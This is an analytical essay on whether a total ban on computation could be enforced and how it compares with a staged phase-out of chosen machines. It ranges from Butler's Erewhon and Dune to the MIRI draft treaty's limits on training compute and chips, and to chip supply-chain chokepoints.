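# Banning All Computation: Whether It Could Be Enforced, and How It Compares with Removing Machines Selectively and in Stages

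## Two ways of getting rid of machines

A total ban on computation forbids making, owning or using any computer. A computer here means any machine that stores instructions and carries them out on data, whether it fills a warehouse or sits inside a washing machine. No state has enacted such a ban. The idea goes back to an 1863 letter in a New Zealand newspaper, when people were worried about steam engines, and it passed from there into two widely read novels. The draft treaties and bills of 2025 and 2026 that would limit the hardware behind artificial intelligence (AI) are much narrower, but enforcing them would raise some of the same difficulties.

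The main alternative to banning all computation is a selective phase-out, also called pruning, which removes chosen kinds of machine on a schedule while others stay legal. A society that fears its machines has to ask whether it could enforce a total ban and whether pruning would serve it better.

People who argue about this tend to run two choices together. Scope is how much to remove, all machines or some. Pace is how quickly, at once or in stages. Either choice of scope can go with either choice of pace, which gives four policies:

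- All machines, at once. The English writer Samuel Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, the newspaper letter of 1863, called for this.
- All machines, in stages. To take an invented example, a state might close its computer factories this year, forbid sales after five years and forbid possession after twenty.
- Some machines, at once. Butler, in *Erewhon*, a satirical novel of 1872, imagined a country that destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years and kept the older ones.
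- Some machines, in stages. Between 2009 and 2012 the European Union took most ordinary incandescent light bulbs off the market in yearly steps, starting with the brightest.

The usual comparison, between removing all machines at once and removing some in stages, varies both scope and timing. If the phase-out looks safer, the reason might be the exemptions or the timetable, and a government that cannot tell which may keep the wrong one. Butler's own writings are a good example of how scope and timing get confused.

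### Butler's letter and the Erewhonian compromise

The short letter draws on Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published four years earlier. Butler adds a mechanical kingdom to the mineral, vegetable and animal ones. It began with the lever and had advanced to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship afloat. He argues that machines change far faster than animals because people keep the better designs and drop the rest, as natural selection does with living things. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which Butler expects to serve machines as intellect has served humans. He concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Humans would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to humans, and would probably live well, since the machines would need people to feed and repair them and to help build their young.

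Butler calls for "war to the death" against machines, with no exceptions and no quarter. He counts the lever, the wedge, the screw and the pulley as machines, so even crowbars and well ropes would have to go. He accepts this, and wants people to return to "the primeval condition of the race". He does not say who would destroy the machines or how anyone would check that it had been done. He does anticipate the objection that it cannot be done, and answers that if people are unable to destroy their machines, the mischief has already happened and their servitude has begun.

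No evidence could count against this argument, because on its logic people should destroy the machines if they can, and being unable to do so proves the danger. Nobody could plan a policy from this. Still, the first person to propose a total ban saw at once that its weak point was whether people could carry it out.

Butler rewrote the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for *Erewhon*. In the revised edition of 1901, a young traveller crosses a mountain range and finds a handsome, courteous people who live much as Europeans did in the twelfth or thirteenth century. A magistrate has him searched and finds his watch. The traveller first takes the magistrate's look for fear, then recognises it as hatred. The magistrate leads him to the town museum, where pieces of steam engine, a rotting railway carriage and several old watches lie in cases, and calms down only when the traveller signals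 that the museum can have the watch. The traveller goes to prison, though a comfortable one. The country's courts punish illness as a crime, and his language teacher later explains that owning a watch is almost as bad as having typhus.

An antiquary explains this to the traveller and gives him a copy of the book that led the Erewhonians to destroy their machines. Four or five hundred years earlier (Butler gives both figures), their machinery was more advanced than Victorian England's. Then a professor wrote *The Book of the Machines*, which repeats much of the 1863 letter at greater length. The professor fears the speed at which machines are turning into something else, not any machine that already exists. He would therefore destroy the more advanced ones, though he grants that they are harmless in themselves.

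Butler's professor retreats from the 1863 position on how many machines to destroy. He argues that if every machine vanished at once, including every knife and rag of clothing, along with all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics, mankind would be extinct in six weeks. A few stragglers might linger, but within a year or two even they would be worse off than monkeys. He concludes that complete annihilation of machines is out of the question, and that people should instead destroy "as many of them as we can possibly dispense with".

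The professor's example does not support his conclusion about how much to destroy, because it is mostly about how fast things are destroyed. The disaster he describes is harsher than any ban, since it takes away the stored food and the know-how along with the tools, all in an instant. That is a reason not to remove everything at once, but he never considers removing everything over ten generations. Perhaps people cannot live without knives and clothing, however slowly they are removed. In that case he is right about how much to destroy, but the "one moment" in his example is irrelevant.

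In a later passage on pace, the professor writes that steam power has allowed the population to grow. Withdrawing it suddenly would be like doubling the population overnight with no extra food, rather than returning society to where it was before steam. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country's farms and railways can feed 10 million people with engines and 5 million without. If the engines stop in one season, 5 million people go hungry. If the government retires them evenly over fifty years, the country loses food for another 100,000 people each year, a gap that new farmland, imports or a lower birth rate might close. The slower pace gives people time to adjust, but the old methods still feed only 5 million unless someone improves them.

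The professor still wants to act quickly. He admits that the rebellion will cause "infinite suffering" but asks how much worse it would be to rebel later, when people depend on machines even more. This is a serious argument for speed, but it is in tension with the steam passage, because growing dependence makes sudden removal deadly as well as making delay more harmful. He is less persuasive about why anyone should rebel at all. Some of his contemporaries say that humans will be better off as the machines' domestic animals than they are now. He hardly disputes this, and replies that he shrinks with horror from the thought that anything could supersede his race and expects his countrymen to feel the same.

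The professor asks for the destruction of all improvements made in the previous three hundred years. He wanted to go back another two hundred years but gives those up as a compromise, warning that less than three hundred will be insufficient. The parties spend several years arguing over a kind of mangle, a laundry press that the country's washerwomen rely on. They finally rule it dangerous and settle on 271 years, a limit just long enough to include it. The law also forbids all further invention.

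A cut-off by age has one merit: an official needs to know only when a machine was invented, not what it can do. The drawback is that the law uses age as a substitute for danger, so it also bans machines such as the mangle, a laundry press that had no part in what frightened the professor. The 271-year cut-off is an early example of a threshold, a numerical limit beyond which the law forbids a machine. Modern proposals set the limit in units of computing power.

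One writer in Erewhon had argued against destroying the machines, on the grounds that they are limbs people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred passengers can own at once. On this view, machines are not a rival race to fear, and destroying them amounts to amputation. The writer lost the debate, but Butler had also published a version of this argument in the same New Zealand newspaper soon after the letter, and he wrote in 1901 that it had led him to a theory he still believed.

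Destroying the machines plunged the country into misery, and a reaction against it nearly succeeded. "Machinists" and "anti-machinists" fought for many years in a civil war that is said to have halved the population. The anti-machinists won using every known improvement in weaponry and several weapons they invented during the fighting, so they exempted themselves from the ban while they enforced it. Afterwards they wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics.

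Some machinery survived even then. About two hundred years before the traveller's arrival, when feelings had cooled, antiquaries searched for fragments and hidden machines and wrote countless treatises on what each had been for. None of them considered using the machines again. By the traveller's day, offences were so rare that the authorities could be lenient with a foreigner who carried a watch.

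So the Erewhonians chose the "some, at once" option. They kept every machine older than the cut-off and still lost half their people. A novel isn't evidence about real populations, but the story is coherent, and in it the exemptions do little to soften the sudden change.

Butler meant the machine chapters as a parody of a way of reasoning, not as a proposal. In his preface of June 1872 he complained that reviewers had taken them for an attack on Darwin, whom he admired. He wrote that his target was the "specious misuse of analogy" in another book, which he declined to name. His narrator calls the Erewhonians a people "quick to offer up common sense at the shrine of logic". The mangle is a joke, but it may be a fairly accurate picture of how technical regulations are drafted.

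### The Butlerian Jihad

The popular name for a revolt against computers, the "Butlerian Jihad", comes from *Dune* (1965), by the American novelist Frank Herbert. The novel is set in an interstellar empire more than ten thousand years after the Jihad. Its glossary defines the Jihad as "the crusade against computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots" and gives start and end dates 93 years apart. Critics have often traced the name to Samuel Butler, though others dispute the connection.

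The same entry gives the commandment that remained after the fighting: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." This is much narrower than the crusade. Read literally, it would allow a pocket calculator, and it forbids making a machine like a human mind but not owning one. The empire's practice falls between the two. DiTommaso (1992), in *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune*, describes an "index of acceptable machines" and a technology that the Jihad brought to a "specialized and codified halt". Herbert's glossary lists the servok, a clock-set device, as one of the few automatic mechanisms that remained legal. Another entry names Ix and Richese, two planets that escaped the worst of the Jihad and lead the empire in machinery.

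People took over the work of the lost computers. The empire trains "mentats" to calculate and analyse, the Spacing Guild specialises in mathematics and navigation, and an order of women called the Bene Gesserit works on politics and selective breeding. In DiTommaso's reading, this arrangement damaged society, because closed groups controlled each skill, the Guild monopolised space travel, and almost nobody could leave their social rank. Butler's professor expected famine and anarchy, but Herbert imagined a civilisation that survived the loss of its computers and then stagnated for thousands of years.

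Herbert's reason for the revolt is also different. In *Dune*, a Bene Gesserit elder explains that people had handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of freedom, which "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". In a later novel, the emperor Leto II calls the target "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". If that is the trouble, destroying the machines solves only part of it, because the people who want to rule others with them remain. *Dune notes*, an online collection of passages from Herbert's novels with commentary, makes a strong case that the Jihad was never a war against murderous robots, a version that comes from prequels other writers published after his death. Herbert himself liked computers, and in a guide for home users he wrote that the idea of computer intelligence one day defeating human intelligence was good drama but "ain't gonna happen".

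The crusade also did not get rid of every machine. *Dune notes* mentions a fencing machine, close to a robot, that is fashionable and slightly disgraceful to own, with an "aura of aristocratic vice." The Ixians go back to building devices in the image of the mind. One character has a vision of "seeking machines" that hunt the last humans in their burrows, and the commentary connects it with Ixian experiments on self-guiding weapons. The Ixians, manufacturers Herbert's empire had always tolerated, therefore bring it close to extinction.

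The Jihad does not belong under "all, in stages", even though it took 93 years. Herbert calls the period "two generations of chaos", and in chaos nobody has a date to prepare for. For a town that loses its machines one morning, a long war over machines can be as abrupt as the clean sweep in Erewhon.

### From steam engines to AI chips

The argument moved from fiction into public debate in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil disagreed over "relinquishment", which means deliberately giving up a technology or a line of research. It has since come to centre on a particular kind of computer.

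A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries up to billions of microscopic switches, which do a computer's work. A fab is a factory that makes chips. An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI needs. Companies normally install AI chips by the thousand in data centres, which are large buildings full of linked computers. Computing power is commonly measured against the H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. A machine with the computing power of ten H100s counts as ten H100-equivalents, whatever chips it contains.

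Training builds an AI model from data by repeatedly adjusting the numbers that make up the model until its outputs fit the examples. Inference runs the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 FLOP a second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 H100s run for thirty days, about 2.6 million seconds, at 40 per cent of full speed. The run takes 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million, or about 10^24 FLOP.

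These distinctions give a modern legislator ways to limit a ban that Butler's professor lacked. A ban on training alone would stop new models but leave existing ones running. A ban on AI chips would cover both training and running models in data centres, but not the computers in washing machines.

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft international agreement to prevent anyone from prematurely building AI more capable than humans. MIRI, a Californian nonprofit, regards such AI as a threat to human survival. The agreement would limit the size of training runs and put large collections of AI chips under international monitoring, but let people keep ordinary computers.

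## Defining which machines are forbidden

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, had to specify which computers are ordinary enough for people to keep. A ban on all computers would also need a definition, because an inspector who opens a kitchen cupboard would have to know what counts as a computer. The theory of computation gives little help with this.

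### Computation without chips

The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose calculating engine of brass gears in the 1830s but never finished it. In 1941 the German engineer Konrad Zuse completed the Z3, which calculated with more than 2,000 telephone relays, switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. Long before either machine, "computers" were people who did calculations with pen and paper.

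Alan Turing started from such a clerk in the 1936 paper that founded the theory of computation. His imaginary machine reads a symbol, writes another according to a fixed list of rules, and moves one square along a tape. Turing showed that one machine of this kind can imitate all the others if its tape carries the right instructions. Theorists call a system with this ability universal, and some very simple systems have it. One example is Rule 110, which anyone can run with a pencil on squared paper. It consists of a row of black or white cells, and at every step each cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that Rule 110 is universal, so with enough cells and time it can compute anything a computer can.

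A law against everything that can compute would forbid squared paper, which is harmless because computing on it by hand is so slow. If all 8 billion people on Earth each did one operation every ten seconds and never slept, they would manage 800 million operations a second, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take them about 40 million years. The law has to define forbidden machines by a narrower property than the ability to compute.

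### Four definitions and six machines

A law could define forbidden machines by what they contain, whether they can run arbitrary programs, how fast they work, or what they do. The table applies one version of each test to six objects as sold. The speed limit is invented. The test of use adapts its wording from the MIRI draft, whose definition of AI covers any computing system that thinks, plans or learns, or that acts on the physical, social or digital world.

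| | Material: contains a silicon chip | Generality: runs any program its owner loads | Speed: over 10^12 operations a second | Use: does tasks that need thought, or acts on the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed, since the user does the thinking |
| Thermostat | Forbidden if digital | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, read literally |
| Pacemaker | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, read literally |
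| Washing-machine controller | Forbidden if electronic | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, read literally |
| Games PC | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on the program |
| Data centre | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless locked to one program | Forbidden | Depends on the program |

The material test, which forbids any machine containing a silicon chip, is the easiest to apply because an inspector only has to open the machine and look. But it would ban a digital thermostat and allow an older one that does the same job with a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and breaks a circuit. It would also ban camera sensors and simple amplifiers, which contain chips but run no programs. Yet it would allow a computer built from a warehouse full of relays, and it would encourage people to make fast processors from materials other than silicon.

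Generality comes closest to what people mean by a computer, but most modern washing machines contain a microcontroller, a small general-purpose computer on a single chip, which the factory loads with one program. If the law applies the test to the whole product, the washing machine is legal, but so is a data centre whose owner has locked it to a single finished AI model. If it applies the test to the chip inside, the washing machine, the digital thermostat and most pacemakers become illegal. Locks also fail, as in 2014, when a security researcher got the computer game *Doom* to run on an office printer.

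A speed limit works best for these six objects, though the games PC is a hard case. A top graphics card does more than 10^14 low-precision operations a second, a tenth of an H100 or more, because drawing a scene and training an AI model need much the same arithmetic. A limit strict enough to stop someone building an AI cluster out of graphics cards would also take them away from people who play games. A speed limit also needs a rule about what counts as one machine, because ten legal machines on a fast network can do the work of one illegal machine.

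Defining forbidden machines by their use is the most direct way to target what people fear, and the commandment in *Dune* against copying the human mind does this. But such definitions can be too broad. The wording that Scher and colleagues adapted from a US Senate bill to protect AI whistleblowers could cover thermostats and pacemakers, since both act in the physical domain. They concede that it may be too broad and say it should not cover spellcheckers. They had a reason to make it broad, because a ban on machine learning alone might send researchers to some other route to the same result. A larger problem is that use can change in minutes. The same chips can forecast the weather in the morning and train a chatbot in the afternoon, so an inspector would have to watch them all day.

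### "No gas" and "some gas"

These hard cases are an argument for forbidding everything. If rivals can dispute every line between permitted and forbidden machines, a total ban may be the only rule they can keep. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) gives the classic version of this argument, using the example of poison gas. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War kept gas off the battlefield, largely by unspoken agreement. They could have settled on other limits, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these might have been fairer. But a rule allowing some gas leaves open how much, where and under what circumstances. Enemies who cannot talk must each guess which rule the other will adopt, and "no gas" is the one both will think of. If their first guesses differ, they may lose the chance of any rule.

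Schelling concludes that agreements made with little negotiation need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. In Korea both sides could recognise a war without atomic weapons, but they could hardly have settled on a maximum size of atomic bomb. His later book *Arms and Influence*, quoted at length in the blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), adds that partial limits tend to weaken. Once one target has justified a nuclear weapon, a second will seem almost as compelling, and then a third.

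On this view, "no computers" is a better rule for hostile states than "no more than 16 fast chips". Schelling warned that the only terms on which two sides' expectations meet may involve "unnecessary" nuisance to both. Losing every harmless washing machine would be such a nuisance.

But a total computer ban loses this clarity as soon as it exempts anything. If a government exempts pacemakers, it has nearly as much reason to exempt insulin pumps, then hospital ventilators, then the control room of the power station that supplies the hospital. The police will want computers to help them find other people's, much as the anti-machinists of Erewhon kept their own weapons. Schelling's point about the second and third targets then counts against the ban.

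The reply is strong against most exemptions, though not all. Schelling asks for a difference in kind, and an exemption can have one. "No computers outside the human body" is about as clear a boundary as a coastline. But a pacemaker, which this rule would allow, depends on machines outside the body. A doctor adjusts it with a separate computer, and a factory needs machines to make its chip.

Poison gas is also a poor parallel in one respect, because victims know when they have been gassed, whereas a computer in a cellar gives rivals no such sign. Schelling thought the restraint on gas lasted because each side could retaliate in kind. Even if a ban on computers clearly defined what was forbidden, each rival would have to guess whether the other was complying.

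His argument is also weaker where states can negotiate. He accepted that with enough time and lawyers, diplomats could have put a line across Korea almost anywhere. States have also agreed on numerical limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships, and a 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents.

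### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector can safely test a machine for that. The drafters would have preferred to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. They count arithmetic instead, and their text presumes that anyone who trains beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The main limits are:

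- Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP is forbidden.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Training with less than 10^22 FLOP is free of any oversight.
- Further training of models that existed before the treaty is forbidden above 10^23 FLOP.
- Nobody may keep a set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site.

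The ban starts slightly below the amount of computation used to train recent models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The drafters wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they describe all their numbers as guesses.

The hardware limit counts chips as one machine if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on the same task over a network. Three servers with eight H100s each would break the limit if they were in the same building. A cap on total memory is also meant to make it harder to train a model across several small sets of chips. The drafters found no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so they add up the speed of any chip that could do AI work. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so almost no hobbyists would reach the limit. A lower limit would be harder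 to enforce because small sets of chips are harder to find.

The limit on chips supports the limit on training by making secret training slow. The calculation runs as follows:

1. One H100 does 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the standard format for such comparisons. Sixteen do 1.58 × 10^16.
2. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 50 per cent utilisation, which is optimistic but realistic, the sixteen do 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second.
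3. Dividing 10^24 by 7.9 × 10^15 gives 1.26 × 10^8 seconds, or four years.

With less precise 8-bit numbers, the chips run twice as fast and reach 10^24 FLOP in two years. With 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent utilisation, they take five years. At the 8-bit speed, they would reach 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of 10^24, in 7.3 days, so a determined hobbyist could do it unseen. Ten such sets of chips working together could in theory reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days, which is why the draft forbids owners to network them.

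The number format matters because developers could use it to understate how much computation they used. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre 2024), an earlier proposal for hard limits on AI computation, notes that the speed of AI hardware can vary tenfold or more with the precision of the arithmetic. Someone who trained in 8-bit numbers might claim that each operation counts as half of a 16-bit one. The MIRI draft prevents this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

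Aguirre also wanted to limit how fast a finished model may run, and the MIRI draft has a gap here. Barnett (2026), one of the draft's authors, says in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. A copy of a forbidden model could therefore run on a legal set of chips. Barnett concludes that the scheme is practical only if nobody has yet trained a model that is dangerous to run, including one that could do AI research by itself. In August 2025, the drafters judged that existing models did not obviously fall into that class, but this judgement gets harder to defend as companies automate more of their research.

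### Limits that had to rise

The United States has already tried to control computers with a number. In the 1990s an exporter needed a licence to sell a fast computer to many countries, because officials feared that foreign weapons designers would use it. They measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1991 the government counted a machine of 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. By 1994 it had raised the figure to 1,500. From 1996 it set separate limits for civilian and military buyers in a group of about fifty countries, among them China, Russia, India and Israel. Sales above these limits needed a licence:

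| Change announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in about six years, a factor of roughly 1.7 a year, mainly because ordinary business machines kept exceeding it. Officials argued that they could not control a computer that dealers worldwide sold by the thousand, and manufacturers complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals for no gain in security.

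Congress tried to slow this down. In 1997, after American computers had turned up in a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, it required exporters to give notice of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries and imposed a 180-day wait before that threshold could be raised. Chips improved faster than the threshold could be raised. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as the first personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. By 2001 the government admitted that hardware limits were becoming less effective, partly because buyers could link many cheap computers into one fast one.

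A fixed limit on computing speed becomes stricter every year, because hardware gets faster and more ordinary goods exceed it. Manufacturers and their customers then press for a higher limit, and in this case they got one.

### Limits that have to fall

AI also creates pressure to lower the limit, because better methods and data reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, a trend called algorithmic progress. The MIRI draft puts the reduction at a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 16 chips today would take 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two, and only one after about two and a half years. A limit meant to hold capability constant would have to fall just as fast.

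After four years the figure is a fifth of an H100, within reach of a good gaming PC. Barnett thinks hardware control probably becomes infeasible at this point. By then the two aims conflict, because the threshold has to rise to spare ordinary computers and fall to stop dangerous training.

How soon that happens depends on the yearly factor, and estimates of it vary widely. Barnett cites a range from 3 to 60. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) uses a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months, or about 6.3 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) cites lower figures, with training needs halving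 every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, and the efficiency of running models rising 3.2-fold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

Part of the spread comes from poor data. One method picks a level of ability and tracks the least computation any model has needed to reach it, but companies rarely publish their training figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports estimates from this method ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median near 10-fold, and calls the method quite unreliable. Epoch AI shows how it can go wrong with the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of about 240 million in a year. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but need doubtful assumptions, such as that every laboratory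 has equally good software at any given time. One critic, Parker Whitfill, calculated that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

A more fundamental dispute is whether small computers benefit from algorithmic progress at all. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computing each improvement saved. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. Adding estimates from other studies still left the total below 100.

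They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with the design it replaced, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend for notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain since 2012 of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. For very small runs, the gain was only about 20 times. By this account, most of the measured progress came from spending more on computing, which let companies benefit from a few inventions that work best at large scale.

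This would make a hardware limit safer if the limit left people too few chips to gain much from new algorithms, but sixteen H100s are not that few. Working in 8-bit numbers, they can do 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in about ten days, although the largest models of the time took far more (Aguirre puts GPT-4 at about 10^25 FLOP). More relevantly, Gundlach and colleagues say a cap on training could slow algorithmic progress itself, because nobody could make the big runs that reveal which ideas work. Their evidence is thin at this scale, since they extrapolated from runs at least ten thousand times smaller.

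Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, reached the lowest figure by experiment. They trained models on combinations of public model-building recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better text made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, the two improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can do in about ten minutes, and they left out later stages of training, the source of many recent gains. If they are right about the importance of data, though, a cap on training would do less to slow progress, because people can clean up text without a large cluster.

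The table shows how long a 16-chip limit could stay above one chip at each rate.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in computing needed | Years until 16 chips become one |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 6.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 3.7 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 2.5 |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | 6.3 times | 1.5 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 1.2 |
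| Barnett, top of range | 60 times | 0.7 |

Even the slowest rate leaves a government only about six years, so the disagreement over the exact rate hardly matters for a treaty that its drafters expect to need for decades.

### Restricting research

The drafters would stop this progress by restricting research, which they call "controversial and normally a bad idea" but consider unavoidable. Steady improvement would gradually make the limits ineffective, and a single invention could do so much faster. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut computing needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A wholly different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

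The draft therefore restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training spread across separate sites, and designing or making better AI chips. An international technical body would decide which of this work may continue under monitoring and which must stop. States could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

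Restricting research would gain a lot of time if it worked. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, the 16-chip limit would take 25 years to fall to one chip, instead of two and a half. This assumes that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it by the time any agreement takes effect, and copies of a program are harder to find than scientists.

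Detection is difficult in any case. Scher reports that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. That is half of what the treaty would let anyone keep without supervision, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But the other half needed more, and ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually need enough chips to attract attention. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the right skills, and Scher lists 28 ways of checking on them and their employers, including interviews, resident auditors and automated review of code.

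Forbidden research is harder to define than forbidden machines, because research has no speed or weight to measure. The draft counts data curation among the methods used to create leading models. Much of the progress comes from curation, if Patel and Han are right, but librarians and search companies also curate text. A better way to train a model that reads X-rays may also improve chatbots. The technical body could rule on such cases and change its rulings later, which gives it great power over what scientists may study. The drafters admit that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, but they answer that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. This argument will persuade only people who already expect superintelligence.

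A system for classifying AI research would also face a legal objection in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that it would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning that the government stops speech before anyone has heard it. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. A 1946 law on nuclear research is a precedent. It makes some information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government, but courts have not settled whether it is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

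To win, the government would have to show that the research threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm to public safety. Advocates of the treaty can argue that extinction is irreparable. Immediacy is harder to show, because their case for acting early is that nobody knows when further progress would become dangerous.

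## Stopping the manufacture of new machines

Whatever definition a law adopts, officials would find it easier to apply in factories than in homes. They would also have to start with factories, since collecting old machines would achieve little while new ones were still being shipped. Their success would depend on the kind of chip, because three companies make the latest generation, but more than a thousand production lines make chips of some kind.

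### How an AI chip is made

Engineers first design the chip with specialised software. Many design companies own no factories. One of them, Nvidia, designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues. The American government could order Nvidia to stop. But a finished design is a set of files that people can copy and take abroad, so the design stage is a poor place to apply a ban.

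A fab then prints the design onto a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, by shining patterned light on it, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. ASML sold 48 in 2025 and 44 in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, so an inspector at its factory would have about one machine a week to track. The machines are very hard to copy. Each contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

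If the Dutch government stopped these sales, existing fabs would keep using the machines they have. The government could put pressure on the fabs by forbidding ASML to service those machines. Servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of ASML's sales, which suggests that customers depend on them.

Very few companies run fabs of this kind. The Taiwanese company TSMC did 90 per cent of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026). Chipmakers name each generation after a length in nanometres, though it no longer matches the size of the smallest feature. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought "2-nanometre" products to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, so a regulator has three companies to deal with at the leading edge. *Mechanisms to Verify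 International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 fabs necessary for making AI chips.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make essentially all of it. Finally, a packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit. Packaging used to be a simple last step, but it now determines how fast data moves and how much power the chip uses. TSMC does close to 90 per cent of advanced packaging.

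Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares these steps using an index from competition law. It squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. EUV machines score 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174, while the use of leading AI models scores only about 1,150. A government that wants to deal with as few companies as possible should therefore start with the machinery rather than the use of AI models. Akimitsu finds that a higher price for one of these inputs barely changes the cost of the final product, so a tax would achieve little and the government would have to withhold the machinery outright.

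Several proposals build on this concentration. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a scheme with three parts:

1. Inspectors track every new AI chip from the fab through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre.
2. Governments presume that any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment outside the scheme is forbidden.
3. Any fab that inspectors cannot track has to stop production.

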